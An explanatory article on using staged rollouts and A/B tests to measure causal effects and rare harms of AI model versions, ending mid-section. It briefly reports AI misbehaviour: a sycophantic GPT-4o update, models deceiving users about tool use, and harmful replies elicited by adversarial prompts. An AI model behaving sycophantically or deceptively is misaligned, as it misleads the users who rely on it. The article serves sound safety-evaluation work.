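# Staged rollouts and A/B tests as causal experiments on AI model behavior

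## What releasing a model to some users first can show

A staged rollout releases a new version of a product to a small share of users first, then in steps to all of them. An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares their outcomes. The companies behind AI chatbots and coding assistants use both when they replace one model version with another. A model version here means everything that determines the replies a user gets at a given time: the trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), the settings, the safety filters and the software that serves the model. Staged rollouts and A/B tests both limit the damage from a bad release because fewer people are exposed to it. They can also show whether the new version changed users' outcomes, but that depends on how the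 developer chose the people who got it first.

If complaints about a chatbot rise in the week a new model launches, the model may not be the only cause. In August 2025, users of OpenAI's new GPT-5 posted examples of simple mistakes in math and geography. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), the quality of the model was only one possible reason for the complaints. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, and many users wanted older models such as GPT-4o back. The autoswitcher, which sends each query either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length, also broke for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", as Altman put it. Altman's post, which the software developer Simon Willison copied to a blog (Willison (2025)), also announced higher usage limits, new routing rules and a changed interface.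 A count of that week's complaints can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of these other factors.

A poll is weak evidence that a model has gotten worse. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, asked readers of the technology site Android Authority whether Google's Gemini had gotten worse in recent months. More than 1,200 voted, and over 60% said yes. But the voters chose to take part, after a run of online threads calling Gemini "dumber", and none of them had stayed on an older Gemini for comparison. A real decline would produce this result, but so might readers' annoyance, even if Gemini had not changed.

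### The causal effect of a version

The missing piece is what would have happened to the same people without the new model. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook by two epidemiologists, build the definition of a causal effect on exactly this comparison. Let $Y_i^{\text{new}}$ be 1 if user $i$ would complain this week on the new version, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_i^{\text{old}}$ be the same for the old version. The new version has a causal effect on user $i$ if the two numbers differ. Nobody ever sees both, since a user spends the week on one version or the other, so experimenters usually settle for the average effect over a population:

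$$\text{average effect} = E[Y^{\text{new}}] - E[Y^{\text{old}}]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all users. An average can hide a lot. In the textbook's example of 20 heart patients, ten would die with a transplant and ten without, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died. A chatbot update could likewise leave the complaint rate flat while making things worse for some users and better for as many others.

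Half of the numbers needed to calculate the average effect are missing, and comparing people who have the new version with people who don't is not enough to estimate it. In an invented example, half of 1,000 users are heavy users and half are light users. In a given week, 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users complain, whichever version they have, so the new version has no effect on complaints. The developer lets people opt in, and 400 heavy users and 100 light users do. The new version looks more than twice as bad, because its group produces 42 complaints from 500 people (8.4%) while the old version's group produces 18 from 500 (3.6%).

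Usage is a confounder here because it affects both who gets the version and the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the version. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give a real example of confounding by usage. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more likely to stay.

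Random assignment removes the link between how heavily people use the model and which version they get. If a coin toss decides who gets the new version, each group has about 250 heavy and 250 light users, about 30 people in each group complain, and the false difference disappears. Random assignment also tends to balance traits that nobody recorded, because a coin toss is unrelated to all of them. Hernán and Robins call the two groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would be the same if the developer had given the new version to the other group instead. The average among users who got the new version then estimates $E[Y^{\text{new}}]$ for everyone, the average among the rest estimates $E[Y^{\text{old}}]$, and the difference between the two averages estimates the causal effect. Chance still leaves some imbalance, which shrinks as the groups grow.

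In practice, software assigns versions with a formula. It combines a user's ID with a code for the experiment to produce an effectively random number, then gives the new version to everyone whose number falls below a cutoff. In *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022) say the formula must be fast, keep assignments in different experiments independent, and give returning users the same version even after the experiment expands to more people.

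Averages matter more for AI than for most software. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk by a Microsoft vice president, points out that a new model or prompt rarely gives a clear signal that it is working or broken. Some replies get better and others get worse, so a regression shows up only in the total over many users. However, the total reveals little about any one person. Hernán and Robins mention a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. If a new model raised the risk of some kind of incident by that much, and prevented none, it would have caused two of every three such incidents among its users, but the experiment would not show which ones.

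### What each design compares

Developers have several ways to test a new version, some of which don't show it to people. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate what would have happened if the same people had used the other version.

| Design | Who gets the new version | What the developer compares | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | A random share of users | New-version users (the treatment group) with old-version users (the control group) over the same days | Yes |
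| Staged rollout | A small share first, the canary, then more | Early users with those still on the old version | Only if chance picks the early users |
| Holdout group | Everyone except a random few | The few with everyone else, long after the launch | Yes |
| Limited-access release | Organizations or vetted users the developer picks | Often nothing; at best, the chosen with the rest | No |
| Replay test | Nobody | The new model's replies to past conversations with the old model's | No, but both models face the same conversations |
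| Before-and-after comparison | Everyone at once | Outcomes before the switch with outcomes after it | No |

A/B tests are now routine. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of successive models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, run on randomly sampled groups of users. The staged rollout is the design most likely to mislead, because the term covers both random and non-random versions. Google's handbook chapter *Canarying Releases* describes a canary release, a kind of staged rollout, as "effectively an A/B testing process". That is right when a random share of traffic goes to the new version. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes two ways of widening a release. One goes from population to population, starting with employees or beta testers. The other releases to a random share of ordinary users,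 which grows from 1% to 5% to 10%. Employees can catch a glaring fault early, but the Microsoft team strongly advises against assuming that results from employees will hold for everyone else.

Kohavi and Longbotham warn of novelty effects, where users' first reaction to a change differs from their settled one. A one-week test cannot show this difference, but a holdout group can, because a few randomly chosen users stay on the old version for months for comparison. Limited access, where only vetted testers get the new model, may reveal problems that ordinary users would never report, but those testers differ from ordinary users in whatever ways got them selected.

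Replaying recorded conversations through the new model removes differences between users altogether. Google's engineers describe an earlier form of this, in which the live system answers users while the new release receives a copy of the traffic and the service discards its responses. Replay can't show how users would react to the new model, because no user sees its replies, and the second message in a recorded conversation responds to the old model's first reply.

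The question about launch-week complaints amounts to a before-and-after comparison, which is confounded by time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) reports that different kinds of people talked to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa depending on the hour, the weekday and the holiday season. If a new version goes live just before a holiday, its scores may differ from the old version's even if the model is no better or worse. The researchers therefore ran all the versions they wanted to compare at the same time, so that changes in the mix of users affected each version equally.

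### What to randomize

"Users" is the usual answer, but a developer can also toss the coin once per conversation, once per request, or once per organization.

Choosing the model at random for each request yields far more data points, but it mostly doesn't work for a chatbot, because each reply depends on the earlier turns. It can work for a web page that answers each request from scratch. With a fair coin toss for every request, a conversation of ten turns has only a 1 in 512 chance of coming entirely from the same model. Nearly all such conversations are mixtures, and the new version often has to continue what the old one began.

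Mixing models within a conversation changes the replies. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early turns of a dialogue and another write only the last, for every pairing of nine models and 200 dialogues per benchmark. They compared each result with the last model's score when it had written the whole dialogue. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, GPT-5-nano did 13 percentage points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse when GPT-5-nano had written them. Part of this effect is mechanical, because the earlier model's compliance helps set up the final answer. Even so, in an experiment that assigns each request to a version separately, one version's score depends on which version came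 before it. The two groups of requests also share the same mixed conversations, which tends to make them look alike, so a real difference between the models can shrink or vanish.

Assigning whole conversations fixes this as long as each conversation starts fresh. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of AI agents that write software, used this method and ran each comparison for two to three weeks. But many chatbots now remember users between conversations, so the old version's influence carries over into conversations with the new one. Users also remember their earlier conversations. The Alexa team randomized by conversation and threw out scores from anyone who had already rated the system once, reasoning that a good first experience might raise the second score.

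For a product with memory, the user is normally the smallest safe unit to randomize, and each user has to stay in the same group throughout the experiment. *SAGE* (2026), a study that tested chatbot prompts on live users, assigned prompts by user ID and kept each person on one prompt for a whole round of about 48 hours. Microsoft's engineers note that even with user IDs, people who clear their browser cookies may land in the other group on their next visit. When the customer is a company, the developer may have to assign the whole company to one group, because everyone under one contract must have the same features, as *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains. This makes the estimates less precise, since an experiment on 50 companies has only 50 random assignments, however many people work there.

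Assigning larger units can also reduce interference, which occurs when one user's assignment affects another user's outcome. Suppose two colleagues share a project in a chatbot, one using the new version and the other the old. If the first saves the new model's draft to the project and the second asks the old model to continue it, the control group no longer shows what would happen without the new version. Assigning the whole team to the same version avoids this problem.

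Some interference happens through the developer's own systems, and no choice of randomization unit prevents it. Jeunen (2023) argues in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that competing models typically learn from pooled user data, so each model learns from the other's users. Microsoft's engineers describe how the control group then starts to receive the better content that first appeared in the treatment group, which makes the measured benefit too small. A harm could spread to the control group in the same way.

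### A version is a bundle

Even with the right unit and no leaks between groups, an experiment estimates the combined effect of everything that differed between them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared a candidate model and its editor configuration with the existing model and its own configuration. If users accept more code suggestions in the treatment group, the experiment can attribute the increase to the new combination, but it can't determine how much came from the model and how much from the configuration.

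Hernán and Robins point out that "the effect of a transplant" has no single value if a patient would survive under one surgeon and die under another. "The effect of GPT-5" had the same problem in its launch week, because the model gave different replies under one name depending on whether its autoswitcher was broken or repaired. A developer who wants to measure the effect has to record which combination of model and autoswitcher each user got, and when.

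Microsoft's engineers recommend splitting a complex change into simple ones and testing each. This shows which part caused a problem if the parts act independently, but they may interact. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, in its early assessment, changes in its withdrawn April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone may have done harm together. To detect such interactions, a developer has to test the combinations. Testing every combination takes four groups of users for two components and 1,024 for ten, so in practice developers test the finished bundle and perhaps a few of its parts.

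### Where these designs come from

Kohavi's *Online Controlled Experiments* traces the statistical theory to Ronald Fisher's work at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England in the 1920s. Websites made such experiments easy to run. Kohavi's *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2007) describes an early case at Amazon, where an engineer named Greg Linden wanted to recommend products based on what was already in a shopper's cart. The most senior person involved wanted the project stopped for fear that it would distract people from paying, but a simple experiment settled the question.

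Gradual releases began as a safety measure, and the causal comparison they allow was an added benefit. Google's engineers say that changes to programs or settings trigger most of the company's incidents, and testing beforehand never catches every defect. A canary release, which goes to a few users first, limits how many people an undetected defect reaches. ACM Queue's *Canary Analysis* (2018) explains that the name comes from the caged birds that the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking into mines to detect gas.

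In AI, "staged release" first became widely known in a third sense, the release of increasingly capable versions of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had built in four sizes, and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Each version went to the whole public at once, and OpenAI did not assign users to different versions.

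The staged release gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse, as intended, but no comparison group. Its monitoring found no direct misuse in public forums, and talk of misuse had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk to media attention after the launch. That attention confounds a before-and-after comparison because the news coverage and the model arrived together. OpenAI also couldn't take back a model it had published, whereas it could withdraw a chatbot running on its own servers.

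Alongside the public stages, OpenAI gave four research partners, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, early access to the larger models to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose such partners, partly so that testers need not fear losing access over unflattering results. Such a board could bring in a wider range of testers and more candid ones, but their experiences would still be a poor guide to how often the same things will happen to everyone else, because the testers would be a chosen group.

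## How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

Random assignment makes two groups of users comparable, but a test can still be too small to detect a rare harm. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in a million. About 90% of tests that give it to 100,000 users would show no serious harm, the same result a safe version would produce.

### What zero cases can rule out

Medical statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If none of $n$ users has been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. If each user independently has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance that none of the $n$ users is harmed is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is very close to $e^{-pn}$. That chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. At any higher rate, a test of this size would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time, so the experimenter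 rules those rates out. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, state the rule as a warning that after $n$ patients without a single event, three events among another $n$ are quite possible.

Take a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT has. The developer gives a new version to a random 1% of them, 12 million people, for a week, and nobody comes to harm. The upper limit on the weekly rate of harm is 3 in 12 million, or 1 in 4 million. Among 1.2 billion users, that rate would produce about 300 cases a week.

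The limit also assumes the developer hears of every case. If it learns of only one case in ten, zero known cases among 12 million users could still mean 3,000 real ones a week at full release. A harm that takes months to develop wouldn't show up in a one-week test.

### Comparing two rates

Many harms also happen to people on the old version, so the developer usually has to compare two rates. Two numbers describe how reliable the comparison should be. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the versions don't differ, and experimenters usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. Let $p_1$ be the share of control-group users who come to harm during the test, $p_2$ the share in the treatment group, and $n$ the number of users in each group. For rare harms,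 the experiment needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The formula follows from how much counts of rare events vary by chance. If a group is expected to have 25 cases, the actual count has a variance of about 25. The gap between the two observed rates therefore has a variance of $(p_1+p_2)/n$, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the square root of that. At the 5% level, the experimenter calls a gap real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the true gap equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides (2.80 squared is about 7.85) and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

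| Rate on the old version | Rate on the new version | Users needed per group | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 | 2.4 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 per million | 2 per million | 24 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 1.1 per 100,000 | 165 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |

Detecting a doubling takes the same number of cases at either baseline, because the statistical information comes from the cases. If a harm is ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many users to produce that many cases. So by the time the experiment can reliably detect a doubling, the new version will have harmed about 24 users who would have been fine on the old one, however rare the harm is.

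Small increases take far more users to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two groups' rates. Detecting a 10% rise takes 70 times as many users as detecting a doubling from the same baseline. By the formula, detecting a tenfold rise from 1 per 100,000 would take about 110,000 users per group. But the control group would then have only one expected case, which makes the approximation rough, so an experimenter would use an exact test instead.

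### Why the small group sets the limit

The formula assumes equal groups, but a canary may hold 1% of users. With groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ users, the variance of the gap becomes $p_1/n_1 + p_2/n_2$, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller group.

If the old version of the chatbot with 1.2 billion users harms 1 user per million in a week, the 1.188 billion people still using it produce about 1,188 cases, enough to estimate the old rate to within about 6%. The 12 million canary users would produce about 12 cases at that rate, but the count could easily be 7 or 18 by chance. The experiment is therefore likely to detect an increase only if the new version roughly doubles the rate of harm. With 600 million users in each group, it could detect a rise of about 17%. Adding people to the large group hardly helps, so the 1% versus 99% split is only about as precise as an equal split with 24 million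 users in each group.

A canary that finds no significant difference may therefore be only weak evidence that the new version is no worse. If the canary produces exactly 12 cases, the 95% interval for the new version's rate runs from about 0.5 to about 1.75 per million. A rate at the top of that range would mean about 900 extra cases a week at full release. For a guardrail metric, which must not get worse whatever else improves, the upper end of the interval is more useful than a finding of "no significant difference".

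### Realistic baseline rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for mental-health crises that can go into the formula. Around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. If these shares still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.07% would be 840,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.8 million.

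At these rates, a large developer can detect fairly small changes. Detecting a 10% rise takes about 1.1 million users per group if the starting rate is 0.15%, and about 2.4 million if it is 0.07%.

However, the estimates count people who show signs of distress, most of whom may have been in distress before they opened the chatbot. The harm caused by a new version would be some fraction of that total. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 users with signs of psychosis or mania gets a reply that leads to serious injury, the rate is 7 per million users. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 3.4 million people per group, and detecting a 10% rise would take 236 million. A company with a million users, split equally between two groups, would probably notice only if the rate more than quadrupled.

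### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine makers faced the same problem in the late 1990s with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on a placebo developed intussusception, a rare condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, and US regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998. Within a year, reports of intussusception led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to recommend suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused around one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which would mean about one extra case in the trials.

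The next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, were each tested in a trial of more than 60,000 infants. In RotaTeq's trial, 6 vaccinated infants and 5 on the placebo developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. None of the vaccinated cases came in the 42 days after the first dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. The trial was therefore good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but weak evidence against a smaller one. The 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial could not rule out a sixfold increase.

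Surveillance after approval found an excess of roughly 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 infants with the newer vaccines. Assuming the placebo group's rate of about 15 per 100,000, a trial would have needed about 2.9 million infants per group to detect an excess of 3 per 100,000.

### Grader errors

A chatbot developer can enroll millions of users in a week, which no vaccine maker can do. But the developer has to look for harm in conversation logs, while a hospital can confirm intussusception with a scan. At this scale, an automatic grader, a model that flags harmful conversations, usually screens the logs first.

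Suppose each group produces 10 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is harmful on the old version. The grader catches 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In the old-version group, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

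If the new version doubles the harm, its group will have about 10,180 flags against 10,090 in the control group. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 142, so the 90 extra flags can't be distinguished from chance variation. To detect the doubling from raw flags, the developer would need about 197 million conversations per group, compared with 2.4 million if the grader were perfect.

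More conversations don't help if the grader's error rate differs between the two versions. Suppose the new version writes longer replies, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. That adds 1,000 false flags, 11 times as many flags as the real doubling adds. An experimenter who trusted the flags would report a large and highly significant rise in harm.

A second, more accurate review of the flagged conversations solves much of this. If reviewers could sort 10,000 flags perfectly, they would be comparing 90 cases with 180, a difference far larger than chance would plausibly produce. But reviewers disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers also need to work without knowing which version produced a conversation, or their expectations may shift the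 count, as the grader's false positives did.

### One user, many conversations

Counting harmful conversations instead of affected users can also make a chance difference look like an effect, because conversations from the same person are not independent. Suppose the treatment group has 40 harmful conversations and the control group has 20. If each came from a different person, the difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But if one person in severe distress had 22 of the 40 and everyone else had one each, then 19 users were affected in the treatment group and 20 in the control group, which is no evidence that the treatment harms more people.

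OpenAI's figures suggest that this kind of clustering is common. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. If people sent 20 messages a week on average (an invented figure) and each message with these signs came from a different person, about 0.2% of users would have one. Since the reported share is 0.07%, each affected user would have sent about three such messages on average.

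Several conversations with one user can carry less information than the same number of independent conversations. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 10 million conversations carry about as much information as 2.7 million independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will underestimate the standard error by almost half, and the false-alarm rate will rise from 5% to about 31%. The simplest remedy is to compare users instead of conversations, using one number for each user, such as whether that person had any harmful conversation during the test.

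### Many metrics

Developers usually track several harms at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. If an experiment tested 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and the new version changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Checking one metric repeatedly as the data come in also raises the chance of a false alarm.

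The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of metrics. With 20 metrics, each is tested at the 0.25% level, and the 7.85 in the formula becomes 14.9. Detecting a doubling from 1 per 100,000 then takes 4.5 million users per group instead of 2.4 million. The correction is stricter than necessary when metrics overlap, as when one person shows signs of several problems.

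Bonferroni's correction may also be the wrong choice for a safety team. It reduces false alarms by making real harms harder to detect, and missing a harm may be far worse than spending a week investigating a false alarm. One compromise is to name a few guardrail metrics in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and treat an alarm on any other metric as a reason to run a second test on new users. A developer that only cares whether a harm has increased can also test for an increase alone, which lowers the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 6.2.

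### Precursors of harm

Most harms have more common precursors, which take fewer users to detect. A model has to give dangerous advice before a user can act on it, and most dangerous advice leads to no harm. If 1 user in 1,000 gets a reply that breaks the developer's safety policy, about 24,000 users per group are enough to detect a doubling, compared with 24 million for a harm that affects 1 user in a million. The headline results in OpenAI's October 2025 announcement are about precursors. The company estimated that its updated model gave replies that fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often, but the number of people harmed may have fallen by more or less than that.

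Using a precursor assumes that the new version changes the precursor and the harm roughly in step. This could fail if an update taught the model to add a crisis hotline to every sensitive reply but also made it more agreeable over long conversations. Policy-breaking replies would become rarer, but a user with delusions might still end up worse off. Checking the assumption requires data on the harm itself, which the developer has little of. A company with many past releases could look at whether the precursor and the harm changed together in those releases.

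### Oversampling and reweighting

A developer can also concentrate on the situations where harm is likely. If all the serious injuries happen among the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1% of those users are injured, then detecting a doubling of the injury rate within that group takes only about 2,400 people on each version. To get the rate for the whole population, the developer multiplies the rate in the risky group by its share of users, 0.0007, and adds the same product for everyone else.

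In a live experiment, studying only people in crisis reduces the required sample less than it seems to, because it takes 3.4 million ordinary users to find 2,400 people in crisis. It does reduce grading work and false flags, since nobody has to grade the other 99.93%. Replay tests do need a smaller sample, because the developer can pick risky conversations out of old logs. Williams and colleagues, whose replays could detect new misbehavior only down to a rate of about 0.003%, suggest this approach for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations. If the method for finding risky conversations misses half of them, the estimate misses the harm in that half too, unless the developer also samples conversations that seemed safe.

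Developers can oversample replies as well as contexts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply a thousand times may get a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

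Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled $k$ replies from that version, and estimated the real model's probability of harm as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th reply, the fraction compares how likely the two models are to write it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the real one counts for a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

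The method works only if the unsafe version produces every kind of harmful reply that the real one does. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that matters for the real model, the few examples that appear get very large weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses even though the sample contains many failures.

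*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the example of a model trained to compare secret tokens in code without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures from either the original or the retrained model, so they couldn't show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand runs. The paper's method needs fewer runs. It reverses the change that the training made, continues past the original model until failures are common, and extrapolates back from there. Its estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurement in 37 of 41 cases. Reweighting was more accurate for single expressions, which fail in one way, but made some large errors on longer functions, which fail in several.

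An estimate within a factor of three is useful for ranking risks but much too coarse to detect a doubling between two versions. Such estimates are also rates for particular prompts, and they become rates for users only after the developer weights each prompt by how often people send it. Small differences in wording can change these rates greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their requests, and for one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

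### Variance reduction

Online experimenters often reduce the number of users they need by subtracting variation in the outcome that they could have predicted before the test. If $Y$ is a user's outcome and $X$ is something the developer recorded about that user before the test, such as the previous month's usage, the analyst compares $Y - \theta(X - \bar{X})$ between groups instead of $Y$. Here $\bar{X}$ is the average of $X$, and $\theta$ is the slope that best predicts $Y$ from $X$. This removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between $X$ and $Y$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of users needed by 25%. $X$ has to be recorded before users are assigned to groups, because the new version may change anything recorded later, and the adjustment can then subtract part of the effect.

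This works well for common outcomes like daily usage but does almost nothing for rare harms. Suppose again that every injury falls on the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and that the developer knows beforehand exactly who they are. Since 99 in 100 of these users are still not injured, membership in this group explains only about 1% of the variance, and using it reduces the number of users the test needs by about 1%.

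### Extrapolating from the tail

If a harm is too rare to observe, a developer can try to forecast it from how close test prompts come to causing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the bad behavior. Two prompts that never produce it in testing may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 10,000 and one in a billion. The riskiest prompts matter most, and the more prompts a model receives, the riskier the worst one is likely to be.

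The forecast assumes a regular pattern in how the worst prompt gets worse. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the developer estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the evaluation set. So $-\log Q$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. As an invented example, say that the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt has one in 10,000. The value of $-\log Q$ has gone from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps of the same kind give 6.1 and 4.1, which are probabilities of about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 prompt. A thousand test prompts would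 have yielded a forecast for a hundred times as many.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make each forecast, and compared the forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority must have missed by far more. A simpler method that assumes a bell curve for the transformed probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

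Most of these tests used a convenient stand-in for harm, the probability that the model writes one particular sentence of instructions. In a smaller experiment on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead sampled many replies and checked whether each contained a key word. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues later replaced the stand-in with their own estimates of harm. Their forecasts from 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because all the paraphrases came from the same 309 requests, so a random split probably put versions of most requests on both sides.

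Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast more harshly. They used real prompts that the WildChat dataset of chatbot conversations marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by factors between 5 and 246 at each model's worst deployment size. Because these factors are worst cases and come from only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, they are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its typical size. On other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, the forecasts were more often too high, because the true values flattened out near a ceiling while the fitted line kept rising.

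Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. The first is that the pattern continues in a straight line (on the right scale) far beyond the data, which isn't true for many ordinary distributions. The second is that the test set contains every kind of prompt that will turn out to be the worst. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were built specially to break the model. A test set of 44 usually had none of these and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one, so the line described only the ordinary prompts, and refining it couldn't fix the error. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and note that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model.

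A forecast of this kind describes one version, so to learn whether a new version is worse, the developer would have to forecast both and compare them. An error of a factor of 50 in either forecast would hide a doubling in the rate of harm. Jones and colleagues did compare forecasts, but for two sources of prompts rather than two versions under test. They used the forecasts to choose which of two Claude models would write more effective attack prompts for a given budget. The choice was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the choice was right 79% of the time.

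## Randomized comparisons of model versions on live users

Developers use A/B tests mainly to choose between versions. They compare outcomes such as thumbs-up ratings, days of use and accepted suggestions. These are common enough that a week of traffic can give a fairly clear answer. What a developer learns about a new version depends heavily on which outcomes it compares.

### How a test works

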